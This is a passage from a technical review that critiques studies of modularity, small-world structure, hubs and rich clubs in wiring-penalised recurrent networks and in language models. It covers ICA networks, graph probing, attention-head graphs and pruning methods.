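The 2023 paper also reported small-world structure. *Paying the Price for Reach* (Aslan and Nitschke, 2025) measured small-world structure and modularity in networks of 50, 100 and 200 units, with 20 training runs at each size and penalty strength. The networks had to remember the season and decide whether a food was safe to eat. The small-world ratio $\sigma$ was above 1 in every condition and generally rose with the penalty. Modularity also rose in the 100- and 200-unit networks, but only to between 0.15 and 0.18. The 50-unit networks had a modularity of about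 0.26 when the penalty was weakest, so the most modular networks across these conditions had almost no wiring cost. Every condition included some penalty, so the experiment can't show what happens without one.

A spatial penalty can also make the activity of nearby units more similar. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, assigned 100 units to regions of the human left hemisphere and trained 100 networks of each type on a working-memory task. They used Moran's $I$ to measure how similar neighbouring units were, which is about −0.01 for 100 units in random positions. The networks without a spatial penalty scored −0.01, and those with one scored 0.18. The effect is modest and not very surprising, since the penalty pushed nearby units towards stronger positive connections.

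### Swapping neurons, and evolving them

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) penalizes connections by length and also shortens them by swapping neurons. Gradient descent can weaken a long connection, but it can't move the neurons at its ends. If two neurons in the same layer each have their main partners near the other's position, swapping them shortens both sets of connections without changing the network's output.

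Swapping neurons within a layer changes how a network is drawn but does not directly change its modularity, clustering or rich-club coefficient. It can affect these measures indirectly, because keeping strong connections incurs a smaller penalty once they are shorter. Modules visible in a drawing of such a network may therefore have existed before the swaps, with their neurons scattered.

Connection costs have a similar effect when networks evolve instead of learning by gradient descent. In simulated evolution, a program makes random changes to a population of networks and copies the more successful ones. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that a connection cost led networks to evolve modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that it also led them to arrange those modules in a hierarchy. These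 networks performed better and adapted faster to new environments than networks without a connection cost, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

This is the best evidence here that a connection cost can be necessary, but it may not apply to gradient descent. Random mutation finds useful arrangements only by chance, and a cost removes many of the tangled ones. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once in a direction that reduces the loss, so it may find organised solutions that mutation would miss.

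### Small-world networks that didn't learn

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that small-world structure makes these networks more capable. The researchers trained 11 variants on three simple decision tasks, 20 times each. The main networks had 312 units, matched to neurons recorded in a mouse's visual cortex. Some variants used the neurons' real positions and others a grid. Some started from random weights and others from weights based on correlations between the neurons' activity.

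| Variant | Accuracy on the three tasks | Small-world ratio $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, grid, 2023 penalty | 62%, about 50%, about 50% | Roughly 1.5–2.5 |
| Random start, real positions, 2023 penalty | 63%, 81%, 94% | Roughly 1.5–2.5 |
| Activity-based start, real positions, 2023 penalty | 92%, 87%, 95% | Roughly 1.5–2.5 |
| Activity-based start, real positions, alternative penalty | 99%, 88%, 95% | About 1 |

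The first variant was small-world but performed at chance on two tasks. The last variant's penalty combined weight and distance with a term that matched the network's overall distribution of communicability to the mouse's. It was among the best on every task, although its clustering and path length were close to random. A wiring penalty can therefore produce small-world structure in a network that fails to learn some tasks, and learning well does not require that structure.

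The values of $\sigma$ are also fairly low for the density. Shakiba and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of connections, and at that density $\sigma$ could have been as high as about 10. In networks penalized for distance but not for communicability, $\sigma$ stayed near 1. This suggests that the communicability term matters for small-world structure, though those networks did badly on most of the tasks and might have behaved differently with a weaker penalty.

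The study is weak evidence that a wiring cost improves learning. Its ordinary L1 networks scored only 62.5% on the first task and were at chance on the other two, including the easy one of remembering whether to respond. All the variants had the same penalty strength, which was probably too high for the L1 networks. In Beyh and colleagues' experiment, the networks with no spatial constraints did best, with 92% accuracy compared with 76% for the spatially embedded ones.

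### Hubs that come from the layout

Beyh and colleagues report the most direct evidence of a rich club. Inputs entered their spatial networks through 14 units in visual regions, and outputs left through 27 units in association regions. They analysed the remaining 59 units, keeping the strongest 20% of the connections between them. As the networks learned the task, the largest hubs gained connections, and the rich-club coefficient rose relative to 1,000 rewired graphs that preserved each unit's degree. Average clustering and participation also rose.

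However, the rewired graphs don't keep the lengths of the connections, and connecting only nearby units can be enough to produce a rich club. If each unit in the 5 × 5 × 4 box is connected only to the units directly beside, above or below it, with no training, the network has 235 edges. The 18 interior units form the rich club, because they have neighbours on every side and so have six edges each, more than any unit on the surface. There are 33 edges between interior units, and degree-preserving rewiring would leave about 12, so the normalised coefficient $\rho$ is about 2.8. Adding the diagonal neighbours raises the density to 16%, close to what Beyh and colleagues used, and $\rho$ is still about 1.4.

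Some evidence suggests that geometry is not the whole explanation. The rich club grew during the phase of training when the weights were departing from the pattern of distances and the graph's connections were getting longer. Beyh and colleagues conclude that the long connections must be useful, because they emerged despite their high cost.

But these long connections may not have been penalized. The penalty is lowest when the weights correlate with a proximity score, which is 1 minus the distance between two regions divided by the average distance. A pair at a quarter of the average distance scores 0.75, and a pair at 1.75 times the average scores −0.75. Weights that followed this score perfectly would be strongly positive for the first pair and equally negative for the second. Beyh and colleagues took absolute values before building the graph, so both pairs would have equally strong edges.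 A long inhibitory connection can therefore keep this penalty low, whereas it would substantially increase the 2023 penalty.

A better null model would rewire the graph while keeping each node's degree and the approximate lengths of its connections. Beyh and colleagues retrained networks on 200 rearranged brain layouts, but they used these to test how well the networks predicted human brain activity. They did not measure rich clubs in these networks, and doing so would not have replaced the better null model, because the rearranged layouts reuse the same positions and a central position would still have many close neighbours.

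The 2023 penalty could also create interlinked hubs in another way. If we count only the direct step, the communicability of two units is $|w_{ij}|/\sqrt{s_is_j}$, so it falls as their strengths, $s_i$ and $s_j$, rise. For a weight of 0.2, it is 0.2 if both units have a strength of 1, but 0.05 if both have a strength of 4. Over the same distance, the penalty on the second connection is therefore a quarter as large. Indirect routes between the hubs may offset some of this reduction, but the formula could still favor connections between hubs regardless of the task.

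Shakiba and colleagues' results fit this explanation in part. They reported assortativity but not a rich-club coefficient. With random starting weights and real positions, the 2023 penalty gave a positive assortativity of 0.4 to 0.5, so hubs tended to connect to hubs. On the grid, assortativity was positive for the two tasks that the networks failed to learn. Penalizing distance alone left it near zero. The networks that started from activity-based weights had negative assortativity even under the 2023 penalty, which means their hubs mostly connected to units with few connections. These networks were also the most accurate, so the tasks evidently didn't require interlinked hubs.

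A network with a wiring cost could still have a useful core. Beyh and colleagues' rich club passes the usual version of test 2, but not one that accounts for geometry. They averaged participation over all 59 units, so the result doesn't show that the hubs in particular connected different modules, as test 3 requires. Test 4 would require removing the hubs.

### Topographic language models

Researchers have also assigned positions to the units of language models, but mainly to study how functions are arranged in space. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained *TopoLM*, a transformer whose units lie on a two-dimensional sheet, to predict the next token while encouraging nearby units to respond similarly. Units with related functions formed clusters resembling those that neuroscientists find in the brain's language system for verbs, nouns and other linguistic categories. *Topoformer* (2025)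 instead restricts connections within the attention mechanism to nearby units. This produced spatial maps of function in every layer of a version of BERT, an older language model, with little loss of performance.

These results show where functions are located, but they don't include measurements of hubs, clustering coefficients or rich clubs. A map doesn't imply any particular graph, because reordering the neurons in each MLP block of a trained transformer so that similar ones sit together would create a rough map without changing any connections. Topoformer's local connections would probably give high clustering if measured, but much of it would be built into the design.

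Among the recurrent networks, *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) comes between the two approaches. Its neurons change position during training, and the distance between them determines how long signals take to arrive. It measures wiring efficiency and how concentrated communication is. A distance cost made communication more concentrated, but this also happened in spatial networks without that cost as the general penalty on weights increased.

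### What to expect from models trained without a cost

The experiments show that particular wiring costs can produce modules and small-world structure in small recurrent networks, but they don't show that a wiring cost is necessary. Modularity also rose in Sheeran and colleagues' L1 networks, and many image classifiers become somewhat modular without any cost for distance. The experiments therefore don't justify predicting that ordinary language models, which are trained without a wiring cost, will have weak modules, roughly random clustering and no rich club beyond what their architecture produces.

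Most language models are trained with weight decay, a kind of penalty on connections that shrinks every weight a little at each step and applies equally to all of them. The L1 networks are therefore a closer comparison than networks with no penalty, although L1 drives more weights to exactly zero. Judging by the L1 networks, some modularity would be unsurprising in a language model, but there is no particular reason to expect small-world structure or a rich club.

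A core in a language model would also be more informative than one in a spatially embedded network, because a pressure to shorten connections could not explain it. The cause would have to be the architecture, the training algorithm or some benefit to the model's predictions. Training the same transformer with and without a penalty on connection length would help separate these possibilities, provided the comparison graphs for the spatial version kept its connection lengths.

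## Do the neurons of language models form functional networks with hubs?

Language models contain groups of units whose activations rise and fall together, and removing a few of these units can ruin a model's output. But the units that researchers call hubs may only be the ones with extreme activations, and none of the studies below shows that hubs link to each other or connect different modules.

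The evidence comes from two methods used in brain imaging. Independent component analysis groups units into overlapping sets that each follow a shared signal. Graph probing builds a functional graph from the correlations between units. Neither method directly shows which units exchange information.

### Independent component analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated the outputs of a model's MLP blocks like signals from a brain scanner. If $x_i(t)$ is the output of unit $i$ at token $t$, independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that it is a weighted sum of a few hidden signals:

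$$x_i(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}\,s_k(t).$$

The program is given only the left-hand side. It first removes the correlations between the units' outputs, then searches for signals that are as statistically independent as possible. In practice it looks for signals whose distributions are far from a bell curve, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. The units with the largest weights $a_{ik}$ form network $k$. A unit can belong to several networks, and each network is only a list of units, with no edges between them.

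Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks using 100 texts from each of four datasets (news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code). They then decomposed another 100 texts from each dataset one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks matched if they shared more than a fifth of the distinct units found across both. For example, two networks of 30 units match if they share 11, which is far more than two random sets would share, though most of their members differ.

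GPT-2 had 2,716 matches across the four datasets, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks per text are too few to reveal them. This might be right, but they didn't repeat the matching with more networks, so there is little evidence of recurring networks in the largest model they tested.

ICA may also be a poor fit for these data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that classical ICA assumes there are as many hidden signals as units, whereas language models probably represent more features than they have units, and those features may not be independent. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that standard ICA doesn't work reliably on modern language models. Its modified procedure produced acceptable results for five times as many layers of GPT-2 small as the procedure it replaced,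 which therefore can't have worked on more than two of the model's 12 layers.

### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each task. They then set the outputs of all ten networks to zero, which affected less than 2% of the model's 9,216 units.

| Task | Accuracy, no masking | Random 15% of units masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
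| AG News (which of four topics?) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.810 |

Accuracy on SST-2 fell almost to chance, so some of these units clearly matter, but probably not because they form networks. On AG News, Liu and colleagues also masked each network separately. Four of the ten caused large falls when masked, including one of only 15 units, while masking the largest, with 72 units, hardly changed the score.

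The sizes of the ten AG News networks add up to 366 units. In another experiment on the same dataset, ten networks together contained only 86 different units. If these were the same networks, the average unit belonged to more than four of them, and at most 14 units were outside the largest one. The network whose loss did the most damage had 36 units, so at least 22 of them would also be in the largest network. Losing the largest network had little effect on GPT-2, so most of the damage would come from the other 14 units or fewer.

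Those few units may be important because their outputs are large. The 9,216 units are the 768 numbers that each of GPT-2's 12 blocks adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the MLP blocks, so they may include outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values. ICA, as Liu and colleagues describe it, would tend to select these dimensions. If two units follow the same signal equally closely but one has outputs 20 times as large, its weight is also 20 times as large, and a fixed cutoff could keep only that unit.

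Random masking is a weak control for this. If a model depends on three particular units, masking a random 15% of units will miss all three 61% of the time. A fairer control would mask the same number of units from outside the networks, chosen to have equally large outputs.

In Qwen2.5-3B, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to exactly zero on five of seven tasks, including SST-2. Guessing would get about half of the SST-2 answers right, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers. Such a general breakdown tells us little about what any network does. Even before any masking, the scores also depended on the format of the answers. ChatGLM3-6B scored only 0.107 on QNLI, a task with two possible answers. Liu and colleagues report the random control only for GPT-2.

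They also tried the reverse experiment, keeping the networks and masking all other units. On AG News, GPT-2 scored 0.685 with only the 86 units from ten networks and 0.556 without its ten networks, so removing about 1% of the units may have done more harm than removing the other 99%. With 830 units, it scored 0.846, close to its normal accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of units are enough, but they didn't test a random 10%, and the model kept all its attention heads and its residual stream.

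### Functional fingerprints

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *FNF* that separately trained language models mostly don't have similar functional networks. This suggests that language models, unlike people, have no standard set of these networks. FNF stands for "functional network fingerprint", a test of whether one model derives from another.

They extracted 64 networks from each model with spatial ICA, which, as *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) explains, treats the maps showing which units belong to each network as the independent sources. They averaged the activity of each network's members at each token. For each of the 4,096 pairs of networks, one from each model, they then calculated the rank correlation between the two networks' activity and averaged it over several texts. The highest average was the score.

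| Models compared | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Llemma, which had 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are unrelated | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and two models with the same architecture, trained from scratch on other data | 0.30 and 0.21 |

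The last row is the most informative because it shows that models with an identical architecture don't form matching networks, so the networks seem to depend mainly on training. The comparison with human brains is therefore rather loose, and the researchers themselves liken model families to different species.

The score also doesn't measure how similar most of the networks are, because one good match among 4,096 pairs is enough to make it high. It doesn't separate related models from unrelated ones very cleanly either. The researchers treat correlations above 0.5 as strong, but the score for two sizes of Qwen2.5 is below that. ChatGLM2 matched the unrelated Llama 3 (0.32) slightly better than it matched GLM4 (0.29), a later model in its own series, although GLM4 has a different architecture and training method.

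### Graph probing

Zheng and colleagues correlated the residual-stream coordinates of one layer with each other over each of about 10,000 texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long. They then trained a probe, a small predictive model, to estimate the language model's perplexity on a text from these correlations alone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

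The probes explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity in three small models, compared with 39% to 43% for probes that used activations. With only the strongest 1% of edges, they still explained more than 60%. The method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Correlations evidently contain a lot of information about how well a model is doing. But the comparison with activations is somewhat uneven, since a layer with 768 units has 294,528 correlations and only 768 average activations. Text length might also help the probe. Two unrelated signals typically have a chance correlation of about 0.06 over 256 tokens and 0.03 over 1,024, so the graph indirectly encodes the length of the text. Models tend to predict later tokens better because they have more context, so length alone could predict some of the perplexity. Using texts of equal length would rule this out.

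Even a perfect prediction would not be evidence of a core, because the linear probe could do just as well on a graph with no hubs. The probe receives the correlations as one long list and weights each one separately, without calculating any node's degree or identifying modules. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured small-world structure or modularity in these graphs.

They also propose using the graphs as fingerprints. They trained a second program to match the graphs that two models produced for the same text, where 50 is the chance score and 100 is perfect. Pairs of models from different families scored between 87 and 92, and pairs from different generations of the Qwen family scored between 93 and 96. However, LLaVA, a vision-language model built from LLaMA, scored only 68 against LLaMA, lower than the pairs from different families. The LLaVA comparison used different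 texts and much sparser graphs, so its score may not be comparable with the others, but it makes the method look unreliable for tracing a model's origin.

### The default network

To look for hubs, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B over many texts and picked the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every text. They call this stable set a default network, by analogy with the connections that persist in a human brain across tasks.

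The stability is real, but a single token could produce it. Suppose two units vary independently over a text of 512 tokens, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that both have a value of 100 at the first token. Their correlation over the whole text is then about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+511}\approx0.95.$$

Every unit with an extreme value at the first token would correlate strongly with every other such unit, in every text. These units would look like a permanent set of interlinked hubs, even if they were unrelated at the remaining 511 tokens. Many language models have a few extreme values at the first token, and Zheng and colleagues include that token in their correlations. It would be easy to check for this effect by leaving the token out, or by using rank correlations, as the fingerprint study did, because these limit the influence of any single value.

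### Removing the hubs

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on their hubs. In the middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, they set 1% of the units (about nine in the smallest model) to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while removing those with the highest activation lowered it by at least 20%. Removing the highest-degree units lowered it by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

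The rising figures don't show that larger models rely more on hubs, because the larger models started with higher accuracy and so had more to lose. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the falls are percentages of each model's original accuracy and every model ended up guessing, the models started at about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which is roughly what Qwen2.5 models of these sizes score.

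The best evidence that degree matters in its own right is that removing hubs did more damage than removing high-activation units in all five models, and nearly twice as much in the largest. But a ranking by average activation could easily miss the units in the example above. A unit with one value of 100 and 511 ordinary ones has an average absolute activation of about 1.0, barely above the 0.8 of a unit without the extreme value, though its degree would be far higher. Ranking by degree may therefore just be a better way to find units with rare extreme values. A matched control would compare each hub with a non-hub that has the same average, variance and maximum.

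Setting a unit to zero can also disrupt later layers that depend on its activation being around, say, 50, whether or not the unit carries any information about the text. Replacing each hub's activation with its usual value at that token position would keep the constant part and remove only what varies with the text. If the model still worked, that would suggest it relies on the hub mainly for a constant value rather than for information about the text.

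Low-degree units also matter. When Zheng and colleagues removed the 25% of units with the lowest degree from one layer of the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 11.73%, and removing about half reduced it to the level of guessing. The model therefore needs more than a few hubs in that layer to stay accurate.

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, repeated the removal in models that take both images and text. Here too, removing the top 1% of neurons by degree did the most damage, although the most sensitive layer was 11 in one model and 0 in another. They also scaled the activations of a few chosen hubs up or down, and accuracy fell in both directions. They didn't run the same test on non-hubs with equally large activations, so this doesn't show that accuracy fell because the neurons were hubs.

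In another experiment, He and colleagues changed one unit in a strongly connected pair. Copying its partner's activation caused little harm, a random replacement caused more, and the negative of the partner's activation caused the most. They take this as a sign that the relation between the two units matters. But the same ordering would appear if only the size of the change mattered. If both units have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the average squared change is 0.2 for the copy, 2 for an unrelated signal and 3.8 for the negative.

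### Links between hubs and across modules

Neither graph-probing study measures whether the hubs form a rich club. Any correlation graph has extra triangles, which would make a rich club likely, so a test would need randomised graphs built from valid correlation matrices. The graphs also cover one layer at a time, so they can't show whether a hub passes anything between layers.

There is also no evidence that the hubs connect different modules. Zheng and colleagues found one unit in Qwen2.5-0.5B that seemed specialised. Fixing its value changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and technology questions as to social science questions. But a single specialised unit is not a module, and the ratio is probably inflated because they found the unit by testing units one after another.

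Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for modules across all the layers of three Qwen2.5 models. Their program divides the neurons and a collection of texts into paired groups, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its paired texts. The groups corresponded to recognisable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 15 groups in the 7B model, a simple classifier identified a text's category from each group's average activity with 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for groups found by k-means.

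Yu and colleagues describe linguistics and translation as a central hub that other functions draw on. They base this on where those modules appear in a two-dimensional picture of the neurons. They didn't calculate a hub measure or remove the modules to see whether other functions suffered. The program also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron serves several equally, and it rewards modules of similar size. It will therefore return a tidy set of modules whether or not the model has one.

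Vision-language models offer a more natural division, because their tokens come from either the image or the text. He and colleagues found that hubs in the combined graph were more stable across inputs than hubs in graphs of image tokens or text tokens alone. The combined hubs might integrate visual and textual information, but He and colleagues don't treat stability as direct evidence of this. Units could also become hubs just because their activations differ between image and text tokens. If two units are uncorrelated within each kind of token, but both average two standard deviations higher on text tokens than on image tokens, their correlation over an equal mix of the two kinds is 0.5.

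A more direct test would be to find units that are hubs in both the image graph and the text graph, then replace each unit's activation on a token with its average for that kind of token. If these units connected vision and language, the model should still recognise objects and understand sentences, but fail at questions that require both.

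## Is small-world structure among attention heads linked to better reasoning?

Huang and colleagues report that language models that do better on an abstract reasoning test also have a higher small-world index among their attention heads. But the index is just as closely related to model size, and the heads that matter most for the test tend to connect within one community, whereas a connective core would be expected to link different communities.

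### How Huang and colleagues built the graph

The nodes are attention heads. Each model answered 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a set of puzzles with hidden rules, half from level 1 (rules about attributes) and half from level 2 (spatial rules). The researchers recorded each head's query, the vector that determines where the head attends, and averaged it over the tokens of each answer. This gives each head a table with one row per question and, in most of these models, 128 columns.

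They compared the tables with canonical correlation analysis. After dropping minor directions of variation, this method finds a weighted sum of one head's columns and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the questions. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations are $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_r$, the similarity of heads $i$ and $j$ is

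$$S_{ij}=\sum_{q=1}^{r}\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_q).$$

The atanh function gives extra weight to strong correlations, so one correlation of 0.99 counts almost as much as five of 0.5. Rotating a head's coordinates doesn't change the result, which avoids one problem with graphs of single units.

Huang and colleagues kept the most similar 25% of pairs as edges and calculated a small-world index,

$$\mathrm{SWI}=\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{rand}}}\times\frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{rand}}},$$

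where $C$ is average clustering, $E$ is global efficiency, and the random values come from degree-preserving rewiring. Efficiency has little room to vary at this density, so the index is mostly a clustering ratio.

### The index and the answer loss

For performance, they used the model's loss on the correct answers, averaged per token. A lower loss means the model gave those answers a higher probability. These are the results for level 2:

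| Model | Answer loss | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The two columns rank the models in the same order, and so does parameter count, apart from a tie at eight billion. Bigger models usually reason better, so anything else that changes with size would produce the same pattern. The two 8B models are the only pair of equal size, and their indexes are nearly identical.

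The other evidence comes from Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Between steps 4,000 and 143,000, its index on level 2 rose from 0.46 to 1.19 while its loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37. Model size can't explain this, but almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with the loss.

The timing doesn't fit very well either. More than half of the fall in loss came between steps 65,000 and 71,000, when the index made only 5% of its total rise. Nearly half of the index's rise came after that, with just 6% of the fall in loss. If clustering among heads directly improved reasoning, one would expect the index and the loss to change more closely together.

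Some of the values are also strange. Llama-3.2-1B and every Pythia checkpoint except the last had an index below 1, which means that their graphs were less small-world than the rewired copies. At 25% density, $E/E_{\mathrm{rand}}$ can't be lower than 0.4, because direct neighbours alone contribute 0.25 to efficiency and the maximum is about 0.625. An index of 0.46 therefore means that clustering was at most 1.15 times the random value, and only about half of it if efficiency was near normal. Similarity graphs usually have more triangles than their rewired copies. Huang and colleagues report only the combined index, so the cause is unclear.

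The first Pythia checkpoint has a reported index of 0.46 ± 0.67 over three seeds. Since the index can't be negative, a spread that large would require something like one run near 1.2 and two near 0.1. The reported spreads may be in different units from the averages, but if they are right, many of the differences between checkpoints are within the noise.

Huang and colleagues tried several densities and chose 25% because it gave consistent comparisons across model families. They saw the same trend in graphs built from MMLU, but they don't report the index at other densities. The trend would be much more convincing if it held at 5% density, where both measures have more room to vary.

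*Topology of Reasoning* (2025) also links small-world structure to reasoning, but its graphs represent the states a model passes through while reasoning, not its attention heads. On a set of competition maths problems, a large reasoning model had a higher small-world index than its base model. Its average paths were longer, so the higher index must have come from clustering.

### Important heads stay inside their communities

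The result most relevant to a connective core concerns individual heads. Huang and colleagues divided each graph into communities with a standard program (Louvain) and gave every head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's connection weight that stays inside its own community. The bridge score is the weighted participation coefficient, which is high if the weight is spread evenly over many communities. A member of Shanahan's core would need a high bridge score, so it is nearly the opposite of a "core" head in Huang and colleagues' sense.

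They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the answer loss is to a small change in the strength of the head's output. Important heads mostly resemble other heads in their own community. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter had bridge scores at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest.

This is evidence against a large core of connector heads, but a core can be small. The human brain's rich club, for example, has only 12 regions. The model has 672 heads, so the top quarter contains 168, of which 18 had high bridge scores. Those 18 could include a core, which one could test by checking whether they are hubs and whether they connect to each other.

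The importance measure might also miss connectors, because it scores one head at a time. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analysed ten heads that GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name. Three of them had almost no measurable effect individually but contributed substantially in pairs. A head that combines the outputs of other heads might well behave this way.

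The core scores are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that 49.4% of the important heads and 23.8% of the rest scored above the median. Together these make up only 30% of all heads, though about half should score above the median. At least 134 heads must therefore have exactly the median score, which is odd because the score is a ratio of continuous weights.

One possible explanation is that many heads have no connections at all. The similarity formula adds up $r$ correlations without dividing by $r$, where $r$ is the smaller of the two heads' numbers of retained directions. Heads with more varied queries can therefore look more similar because the sum has more terms. Chance also raises the sum, since two unrelated heads that each keep 100 directions have squared canonical correlations that average about 0.5 over 200 questions.

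In the extreme case, every direction contributes equally and the similarity depends only on $r$. The top 25% of pairs would then be all the pairs within the half of the heads with the most directions, since $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. Those heads would form a clique, and the other half would have no edges. Every head in the clique would have a core score of almost exactly 1, though rounding could make many of them tie and others score slightly higher. No rewiring would be possible, so the small-world index would be 1, compared with the real value of about 1.2 for this model.

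A head with no edges would get a core score of 0 and the maximum bridge score of 1, because the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. A "high bridge" head could therefore have no connections. If the real graph resembles this, the 89.3% may largely mean that important heads have more varied queries. Dividing the similarity by $r$ and leaving out unconnected heads would test this.

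The communities might also just be groups of neighbouring layers, whose heads receive similar inputs. Huang and colleagues don't report how closely the communities follow the layers, or whether each has a particular function. Wang's graph of GPT-2 small, built from weights, gives better evidence of specialised communities. One community contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing that community reduced the model's copying from context by 94.7%.

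### Pruning by core and bridge scores

Huang and colleagues then tested whether protecting heads with high core and low bridge scores preserves performance. Their method, Small-World Allocation, decides how heavily to prune each part of the model. Each head gets a priority of

$$p_i=\tilde B_i\,(1-\tilde C_i),$$

where $\tilde B_i$ and $\tilde C_i$ are its percentile ranks for bridge and core score. The average priority of a layer's heads determines how heavily the program prunes the whole layer, including its MLP block. The individual priorities then divide the attention pruning among the heads.

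The method did better than uniform pruning and two rival allocation methods in all six models, with perplexity on Wikipedia text up to 20% lower than the best rival's. In Llama-3-8B, with 70% of the weights removed by the pruning program Wanda, it raised average accuracy on seven standard tasks from 27.6% to 37.9%, compared with 35.9% for the best rival.

These gains don't show that the head scores identify the right heads. The researchers also tried using only the layer averages or only the head priorities. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen3-8B with 70% of its weights removed, using two pruning programs (lower is better):

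| How the pruning was divided | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| By layer averages only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| By head priorities only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| By both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

The model did considerably worse with head priorities alone than with uniform pruning. Huang and colleagues describe both levels as helpful because they compare the partial versions only with the full method. The head priorities seem to help only once the layers have the right budgets.

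The layer averages might work because they partly reflect depth. ATP, a rival method that doesn't use graphs, prunes later layers more heavily than earlier ones and also usually beats uniform pruning. Shuffling the priorities among the heads within each layer would keep the layer budgets the same and show whether it matters which heads the program protects.

The tests are also only fairly loosely related to reasoning. Perplexity on Wikipedia measures text prediction, and gains were similar whether the graphs were built from maths problems, science questions or general-knowledge questions. The one test on abstract puzzles after pruning only checked whether the answer grid had the right shape. On puzzles about moving objects, the pruned Qwen3-8B got the shape wrong 40% of the time with the new method and 44% with uniform pruning, and each figure had a spread of about nine points.

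Pruning also breaks the link between a higher index and better performance across models. After SparseGPT uniformly pruned half the weights, Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher index than Qwen3-14B (0.84 against 0.80) but much lower accuracy on the standard tasks (45.5% against 57.1%).

### Synergy and redundancy between heads

Two other studies connect heads by how they jointly predict what happens next. Both studies distinguish redundancy, information that either of two sources provides by itself, from synergy, information that they provide only together. If you toss two coins, for example, you have to see both to know whether they match.

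In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas, Shanahan and colleagues (2026) recorded the size of each head's output at every token of a 100-token response. For each pair of heads, they calculated how well the current sizes predicted the sizes at the next token, and how much of that predictive information was synergistic or redundant at both steps. Heads in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while those in early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

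They then used synergy and redundancy as edge weights. In every model they examined, the synergy graph had higher global efficiency and lower modularity than the redundancy graph, as earlier work had found in the human brain.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to five models, using ten maths questions, and called the two quantities composition and preservation. Their composition graphs also tended to be more integrated, particularly in the middle layers, and their preservation graphs more modular, though the difference was less clear in Gemma 3. They don't treat these graph measures as primary evidence, because the results depend on how one builds the graphs.

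Huang and colleagues' edges join heads that respond alike, so they probably reflect redundancy more than synergy. If so, all three studies found modules among similar heads. Huang and colleagues identify the important heads as those that stay inside a community, whereas the other two groups identify them as those with mostly synergistic interactions. The same heads could fit both descriptions, but nobody seems to have calculated both sets of scores for one model.

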